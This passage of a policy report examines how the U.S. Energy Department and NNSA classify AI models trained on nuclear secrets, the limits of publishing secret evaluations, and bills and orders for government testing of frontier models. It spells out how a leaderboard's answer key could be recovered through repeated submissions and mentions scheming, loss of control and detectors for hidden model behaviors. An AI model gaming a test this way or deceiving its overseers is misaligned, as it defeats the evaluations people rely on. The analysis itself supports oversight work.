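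Government-wide guidance doesn't settle the question either. The ISOO (2026) notice, from the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives, bars federal staff from putting classified information into AI systems that aren't approved for it. It doesn't cover the status of a model trained on that information, and it is based on the executive orders for ordinary secrets, not on the Atomic Energy Act. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing 'classification guide' for large language models* (2024) reported that the Pentagon was writing a classification guide for language models. The Energy Department doesn't appear to have published one.

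Even a correct classification for the whole model wouldn't be enough, because people with the same clearance may be allowed to see different information. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, has warned that a model trained on military secrets could create problems if everyone in the Defense Department used it, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military*. Similarly, a weapons laboratory that trained a model on the features that prevent unauthorized use of a warhead might have to keep the model from everyone without special access to that information. A safer design leaves the most sensitive documents out of the training data and lets the model look them up only for people allowed to read them.

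### Sharing weights without sharing data

The three weapons laboratories have trained a prototype language model together without pooling their data. They used "federated learning", in which each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the others only the updated weights. Software averages the three sets of weights, and the laboratories start the next round from the result. Siva Rajamanickam, the project's leader, said that commercial models "often fall short" on questions about NNSA's work because the laboratories' specialized data isn't available to train them (Sandia Lab News, 2025).

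This has the benefit of keeping the original documents where they are, but it doesn't guarantee that their contents stay there. Suppose a toy model has a single weight, which each laboratory sets to the average of its own secret measurements. If three laboratories have one measurement each, of 10, 20 and 60, then each laboratory reveals its measurement when it sends its weight. Sharing only the average of the three weights, 30, would be safer, but the first laboratory could still work out that the other two measurements add up to 80.

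Real models have billions of weights and learn from far more data, so extracting a particular fact is much harder. The example still shows why sharing only the weights doesn't guarantee that the training data stays secret. All three laboratories do classified work and can exchange secrets over approved networks, so the risk is mainly to information that only some of their staff are allowed to see.

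NNSA expects to do much more training on classified data. Si Hammond, who directs its advanced computing program, said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and "consistently retrain" models on such data, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025). *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, a post on the trade blog OrangeSlices AI, describes a panel where ownership of a model trained on several laboratories' classified data was still an open question. It also reports that the laboratories have no shared vocabulary for deciding the classification level of information.

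The review rules also cover a classified model's answers. Under the 2014 order, anything printed from a classified system needs a review, unless someone has already reviewed it or it carries a suitable marking, such as the highest level of any information on the system. The order makes an exception for programs that produce consistent output, such as a form with fixed fields, because the Classification Officer can review the fields once. A chatbot's output varies too much to qualify easily. If a scientist asks it to tidy up an unclassified paper, a reviewer has to check the result before it can leave the system.

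### What a published test gives away

The questions and grades from a test of an AI model's nuclear knowledge can be too sensitive to publish, for the same reasons that limit NNSA's feedback to AI companies. The department has no public guidance specifically on publishing AI tests. But under its "no comment" policy, which Sinkula explains, staff may not tell people without clearances even whether a suspected secret is classified, so publishing a table of correct answers could violate the policy.

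Publishing only a total score can still reveal the answers. Suppose NNSA published 100 yes-or-no questions, kept the answers secret, and let any developer submit a model for an exact score out of 100. An outsider could submit a model that answers "yes" to everything, then change one answer at a time. If the score rose after a change, "no" was right. After at most 101 submissions, the outsider would have the whole answer key. NNSA could prevent this by keeping the questions secret, limiting submissions or reporting only broad ranges, but each would also give honest researchers less information.

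These problems are much smaller for most AI security research. In a test of whether a model can mistake a minivan for a sports car, for example, the correct answers are not secret. Publishing a new attack can help attackers, but it also helps people defending similar models.

### How much the public sees

Neither the department nor the laboratories publish a count of open papers on AI safety and security. Counting the works by laboratory researchers described in earlier sections gives a rough minimum. The count includes only works mainly about attacks on AI models, defenses for the models, or evidence that people can rely on them. It excludes plans, strategies and ordinary cybersecurity, such as Oak Ridge's research on disguised malware.

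| Laboratory | Open works | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 4 | Lantern, SelfGrader, the robustness of shrunken models, and a scheme for judging language models |
| Argonne | 1 | Trustworthy language models for science |
| Livermore | 1 | TrustLLM, with Lehigh University and others |
| Sandia | 1 | The credibility of AI in high-consequence work |

The true total is certainly higher than seven, probably many times higher, and the table overrepresents Oak Ridge because CAISER publicizes its work. A proper count would require searching OSTI's public archive by laboratory and year for terms such as "adversarial" and "jailbreak", and having two people sort the results separately. The Genesis Mission's annual report might help, since the Federal Register text of the order requires it to cover publications. But that report goes to the president, and the order doesn't require the government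 to make it public.

Outsiders can't tell what share of the laboratories' AI work is public, because they don't know how many papers the laboratories hold back. Of the six AI projects that Oak Ridge funded internally and finished in 2025, the laboratory withheld the results of only one, the vulnerability study. This is a single case, and officials may have had a good reason, but it suggests that the research most relevant to AI security is also the most likely to be withheld.

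The seven open works cover methods, general frameworks and models that outsiders can use. None reports how a named commercial model did on questions graded by nuclear experts with security clearances, gives the error of an AI surrogate for a real warhead, or describes a flaw in an AI system on a classified network. Such results will almost never be published, regardless of the public-access policy. At best the public gets a by-product, such as the accuracy figures for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

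### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The main argument for secrecy, which Judge Warren gave in the *Progressive* case, is that nobody can undo a mistaken publication. A laboratory that withholds a harmless paper can release it later. Adversaries also look for commercial secrets. CSIS calls unreleased model weights and training data high-value targets, so a paper explaining exactly how a laboratory protects them could help a thief.

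The department's reviewers have found few mistakes in the records the government has already released. *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) reports that in early 2006 they rechecked more than 2.5 million pages of declassified records at the National Archives and found nine that they thought should have stayed secret, or about one page in 278,000. A single page could do a lot of harm, but with so few errors it's reasonable to ask whether the recheck was worth the effort. The error rate is weak evidence about new AI papers, because these records were old and other reviewers had already cleared them.

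Secrecy makes AI safety research harder to check. Other researchers can't repeat a secret test, so they can't find out whether a result depended on the wording of the questions or an error in the grading. Outsiders can catch mistakes when they can read the work, such as the apparent labeling error in the Lantern paper. If a similar mistake occurred in a classified evaluation, few people could find it, and some of those would be the people who made it.

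Classification also hurts researchers' careers. Other scientists can't cite a paper they can't see, and universities and companies can't easily judge a candidate whose best work is secret. The August order requires federal staff who do research to have a permanent ID number that links them to their publications, but exempts those who do only classified work. The exemption is sensible, but it shows how these researchers can be missing from the scientific record. That is a disadvantage for the laboratories, which already compete with AI companies for staff.

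The incentives also favor caution. The 2014 order sensibly protects reviewers from punishment for a reasonable mistake, but they still have a reason to withhold useful papers, because releasing a secret is a visible security failure and probably nobody will notice a missing paper. Time won't correct a mistaken decision to withhold, since Restricted Data never becomes public automatically. A December 2025 law, the U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025), also requires the department to check documents containing other national security secrets for Restricted Data before releasing them.

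### Ways to publish more

The regulation already recommends that when it is important to give the public as much as possible, authors should put the classified material in a separate addendum and leave the rest open. The August order likewise allows an office to ask for two versions of a final report, one protected and one public. An AI evaluation could be divided the same way. The open part would describe how the examiners chose a model, how many questions they asked, how they graded the answers and how often two graders disagreed. The addendum would contain the questions, the answers and the results.

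Making a harmless version of a secret test is hard. Under what Los Alamos calls the "Keystone Principle", staff may not break classified information into pieces that are each unclassified. So if 500 questions are classified as a set, a laboratory can't publish them as ten sets of 50. It also can't delete the secret questions and release the rest, because nobody marks the individual parts of a document classified as a compilation. It would be better to write a new test from open science, with questions that need the same kind of reasoning but have harmless answers. Cleared staff could then check whether models that do well on the open test also do well on the secret one. If so, outside researchers would have a useful substitute.

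Outside reviewers with security clearances could examine material the public can't see. The JASON scientists did something similar when they commented on the weapons laboratories' AI strategy. For model testing, a few cleared statisticians and AI researchers who don't work for NNSA or an AI company could read the full evaluation and publish a page on whether its methods supported its conclusions. They would need to be free to say that the methods were bad. There is no public sign that NNSA has such a panel for its tests of commercial models.

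Any Los Alamos employee can challenge a classification decision, first with the reviewer and then up to the department's Office of Classification, and the laboratory forbids retaliation. This helps an author whose paper has been held back for a poor reason, though it does little for outsiders, who can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act but often don't know which ones exist.

The department could do the most good by answering the basic questions about AI models in its classification guides. It should say when a model inherits the classification of its training data, who can rule that it doesn't, and when combining unclassified material into a training set makes the set classified. Some of the answers may have to be classified, but the general rules need not be. Without them, each laboratory has to guess, and cautious reviewers will probably guess in favor of secrecy.

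## Proposals to make the department an evaluator of frontier models

The department tests commercial models for nuclear risk in secret, and only with the companies' consent. Two bills in Congress would establish a testing program at the department by law, and one covers far more than nuclear weapons. By contrast, the White House's scheme for reviewing new models is voluntary and gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's agency for codebreaking and electronic spying.

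### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (U.S. Congress, 2025).

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by law. The threshold could therefore be outdated for years, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less computing.

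Developers would have to take part in the program and give the Secretary what is needed to run it, which could include code, training data and model weights. Until a developer complied, it couldn't give anyone outside the company access to the system, including by posting the weights online. These duties would also apply to anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system, so a university that heavily retrained a large downloaded model might have the same duties as Google.

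The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That is doubtful if a court imposes only the minimum, because the largest companies could afford $365 million a year, though it would ruin a small developer.

The bill would stop developers from releasing a model if they don't participate in testing, but not if the model does badly. A company could hand over everything, receive an alarming report and release the model the next day. The bill also doesn't define "participate" or give the department a deadline for finishing a test. If participating only means cooperating, a company could release its model before the tests were done. If it means waiting for the results, a slow department could hold up a release for months. Congress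 should settle the definition and the deadline before it passes anything.

The tests would estimate how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The term covers weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and scheming, which means deceiving the system's designers or operators. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Some of the wording is very loose. Loss of control includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200.

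Still, a legal duty to test for scheming would push the department into a subject its laboratories have mostly neglected while studying outside attackers. The red teams would need skills comparable to a sophisticated attacker's. Where feasible, the department would also arrange independent assessments and "blind" evaluations, presumably with examiners who don't know whose model they are testing.

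Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, covering possible licensing and automated monitoring of AI hardware. The program would also prepare options, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill provides no money for any of this and doesn't mention NNSA or the national laboratories.

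### The ATOMIC Act

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 9965, the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on July 27, 2026. The bill directs NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence *Nuclear* Evaluation Program. The program's name and several of the bill's provisions resemble those in the Senate bill, but the subject is much narrower.

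According to Deseret News (2026), the bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include a model generating Restricted Data or giving help that would probably serve someone trying to develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon unlawfully. The term also covers loss of control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities, interference by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, and scheming that relates to weapons or nuclear sites.

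The item on Restricted Data would cover a model that worked out a secret weapon detail from public papers, much as Howard Morland did. Only someone with a clearance could recognize such an answer, which is a good reason to give this job to NNSA.

| | S. 2938 | H.R. 9965 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department | NNSA, using the national laboratories |
| Who is covered | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years |
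| Risks | Nearly any serious harm from AI | Nuclear risks |
| Compulsion | Duty to participate, a ban on release without it, and fines of at least $1 million a day | Duty to give access; the sponsors mention no penalty |
| Access to weights | On request | "Secure access and technical information"; the sponsors don't specify weights |
| Trade secrets | No specific protection | Protection promised |
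| Reports to Congress | Within 360 days, then yearly | Within one year, then yearly |
| Duration | Seven years unless renewed | Seven years |

Public accounts of H.R. 9965 disagree about which developers would have to take part. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Jacobs' office, says the bill applies only to developers that have invested $2 billion. Deseret News reports that a developer could qualify either by spending that much or by using an enormous amount of computing. The difference matters for a company that trains a very capable model cheaply, or one that rents its computers and spends little on anything else. Deseret News gives the computing threshold as 10²⁶ operations *per second*, which is probably a mistake, since no existing computer is close to that fast.

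The sponsors describe their bill somewhat differently. Jacobs calls its provisions "common-sense guardrails". Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that giving someone outside a company a look at its model is "not putting guardrails on it" and that any guardrails would come later. His description seems closer to the bill, under which NNSA would mainly collect information. Without a penalty, though, NNSA might depend on the companies' goodwill to collect it.

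Caprio also argued that testing the largest developers' models would effectively cover many smaller developers, because smaller companies often train their models on the larger ones' answers. He gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. He is partly right, since a model trained on Claude's answers may acquire some of the same knowledge. But it won't necessarily refuse the same requests, and it won't have Anthropic's filters, so NNSA would still have to test it to find out what information it gives users.

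Neither bill appears to have had a committee vote, and both will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The idea could return in a larger package. A 2026 draft from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a title with the same section headings as the operative parts of S. 2938, along with provisions on children's online safety and AI companions.

### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026, eight weeks before Maloy and Jacobs introduced their bill. Section 3 called for two actions within 60 days.

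One is a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The other is a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government's review could therefore end well before the public gets the model. The order states that nothing in that section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

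The order doesn't mention the Energy Department, its laboratories or nuclear weapons. It gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security, and a consulting role to the Commerce Department. The Energy Department could join only as one of the unnamed "other agencies" with which they coordinate "as appropriate". The companion memorandum, NSPM-11, names the Secretary of Energy, but for work with companies on securing data centers and AI technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

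The order covers models based only on their cyber ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at nuclear chemistry would fall outside it, so the order's scheme doesn't replace NNSA's tests.

The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme can also fail if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, adds that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a secret threshold, and that the public cannot comment on that threshold.

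### How the scheme has worked since August

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but it wouldn't release it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

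Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people familiar with the discussions, reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would review the models. The government would keep them in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean that a company might have to restrict its own staff's use of a model during the review. This would be significant because many proposals for regulating AI ignore how companies use their models before release.

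The framework excludes open models, which is a serious gap for nuclear risk because a developer's filters don't apply to downloaded copies. S. 2938 explicitly covers them, though the department would have trouble collecting a fine from a developer in China. Some smaller developers complain that customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that "we want access to all the models" and that there were many conversations with frontier companies. He didn't say whether any company had supplied an unreleased model, and it was unclear whether the program was fully running, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

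Better evidence of government review came in September, when the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. A senior official described this as the policy for "every new frontier model". So the US government probably does some review of the leading closed models first, but the public can't tell which models it has examined, what it found or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

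It's also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities earlier in the year. A company that has seen this happen may not feel free to decline a review.

A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework in September, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

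### Why the department might be the right tester

The department already has the classified data, examiners with security clearances and secure buildings needed to test models on nuclear weapons. If another agency took over the tests, it would still have to borrow NNSA's experts to grade the results.

The laboratories also have some of the government's largest computers. If the department received model weights under S. 2938, it could run Oak Ridge's automated search for jailbreaks without going through a company's servers. It could also retrain a copy of the model to find out whether its refusals concealed dangerous knowledge.

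According to the 2024 bill to establish FASST, the 17 laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. Most of them work for contractors, which makes recruiting easier. A new testing agency would need years to assemble a comparable staff.

A program established by law would also be more durable. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, depends on agreements with companies and on instructions that a new Commerce Secretary could change. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that one CAISI director was pushed out after four days. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Director told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on advanced models. Both bills would at least require yearly reports to Congress, whoever was in charge.

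### Why it might be the wrong one

The department promotes AI through the Genesis Mission, and its partners in the mission include the main companies whose models it would evaluate. A laboratory that reported a serious danger in Google's model might be criticizing a tool that its own researchers used with credits Google had donated.

Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the department, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress split the agency and gave its regulatory role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The conflict over AI is milder, because neither bill would let the department approve or reject a model. It would become much worse if the oversight plan under S. 2938 led to licensing and the department issued the licenses.

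The department's cutoff of Anthropic, which a federal judge found unlawful, is another reason for caution. Under S. 2938, the department could demand Anthropic's model weights. A testing law should bar the government from using the program to punish a developer, and should let the developer go to court quickly if the government tries.

Outside nuclear matters, the department is strong in cybersecurity, biology and the testing of scientific models, but it has no obvious qualifications to predict how a chatbot will affect civil liberties or the labor market, as S. 2938 would require. NNSA's weapons laboratories would also be an awkward place for such a broad program, because federal law limits NNSA's own AI spending to nuclear security.

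The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. S. 2938 would let one department gather the weights, code and training data of every leading developer, and a single theft could be worse than most of the incidents the program is meant to prevent. The department could reduce this risk by testing models on the developers' computers where possible and deleting its copies when it finishes.

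Other agencies are already doing much of the work. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The NSA knows far more about hacking than the Energy Department does. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports early access for the intelligence agencies but also wants a role for Commerce.

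Some lawmakers would put the Commerce Department in charge. Six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. It would make large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo yearly audits. The largest would also face continuing assessments by licensed private verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or release in an emergency, according to BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). S. 2938 gives the Energy Secretary no such power. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports. The Energy Department is civilian, but the tests under S. 2938 would be classified, so putting that department in charge would do little to address her objection.

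The arguments against making the department an evaluator are convincing for general testing but weak for nuclear testing, because CAISI and the NSA can test for most risks without NNSA but need it to judge secret details about nuclear weapons. Congress would do better to pass something like the ATOMIC Act, with a modest penalty for refusing access and a clear rule on whether developers must wait for results, and to leave general testing to an agency that doesn't also promote AI.

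### Outside assessors and the national laboratories

Whichever agency tests the models, someone has to check its standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the secret threshold and to decide which models cross it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outside expert is able to notice. For example, a hacking test might be so easy that harmless models cross the threshold, or it might miss a skill that attackers use.

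Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint some of its federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors, and names four, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The centers have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they already work with the agencies involved. Because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services that outside assessors have inspected. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

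The proposal is sensible but gives the assessors only partial independence. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which sponsors all four centers, so the assessors would be checking their sponsor's work. The Pentagon is also still fighting Anthropic in court, which could make Anthropic doubt any assessor the Pentagon chose.

Liu doesn't name an Energy Department laboratory, although 16 of the 17 have the same legal status as the four centers she names. The laboratories could do at least part of the job. A Sandia team worked alongside Carnegie Mellon's institute to test detectors for hidden behaviors in AI models, and Oak Ridge already runs large automated attacks. The NSA could pay for the work as a Strategic Partnership Project. The laboratories are also more independent of the NSA than the Pentagon's centers, because they answer to a different department.

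But the laboratories are less independent of the companies, because they can do paid work for AI developers and many of their scientists use the developers' models every day. A laboratory could manage this by choosing assessors who have no project with the developer and barring them from using credits the developer donated. It should also tell the agency that ordered the assessment about any payments it receives from the developer. These rules wouldn't remove the department's interest in the success of AI, so a laboratory would be better suited to checking the benchmark than to deciding whether a company may release a model.

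The NSA could try this cheaply by giving a laboratory several models it has already judged, without revealing the verdicts, and asking for a separate assessment of each. If the two disagreed about which models crossed the threshold, the NSA would know its benchmark needed work.
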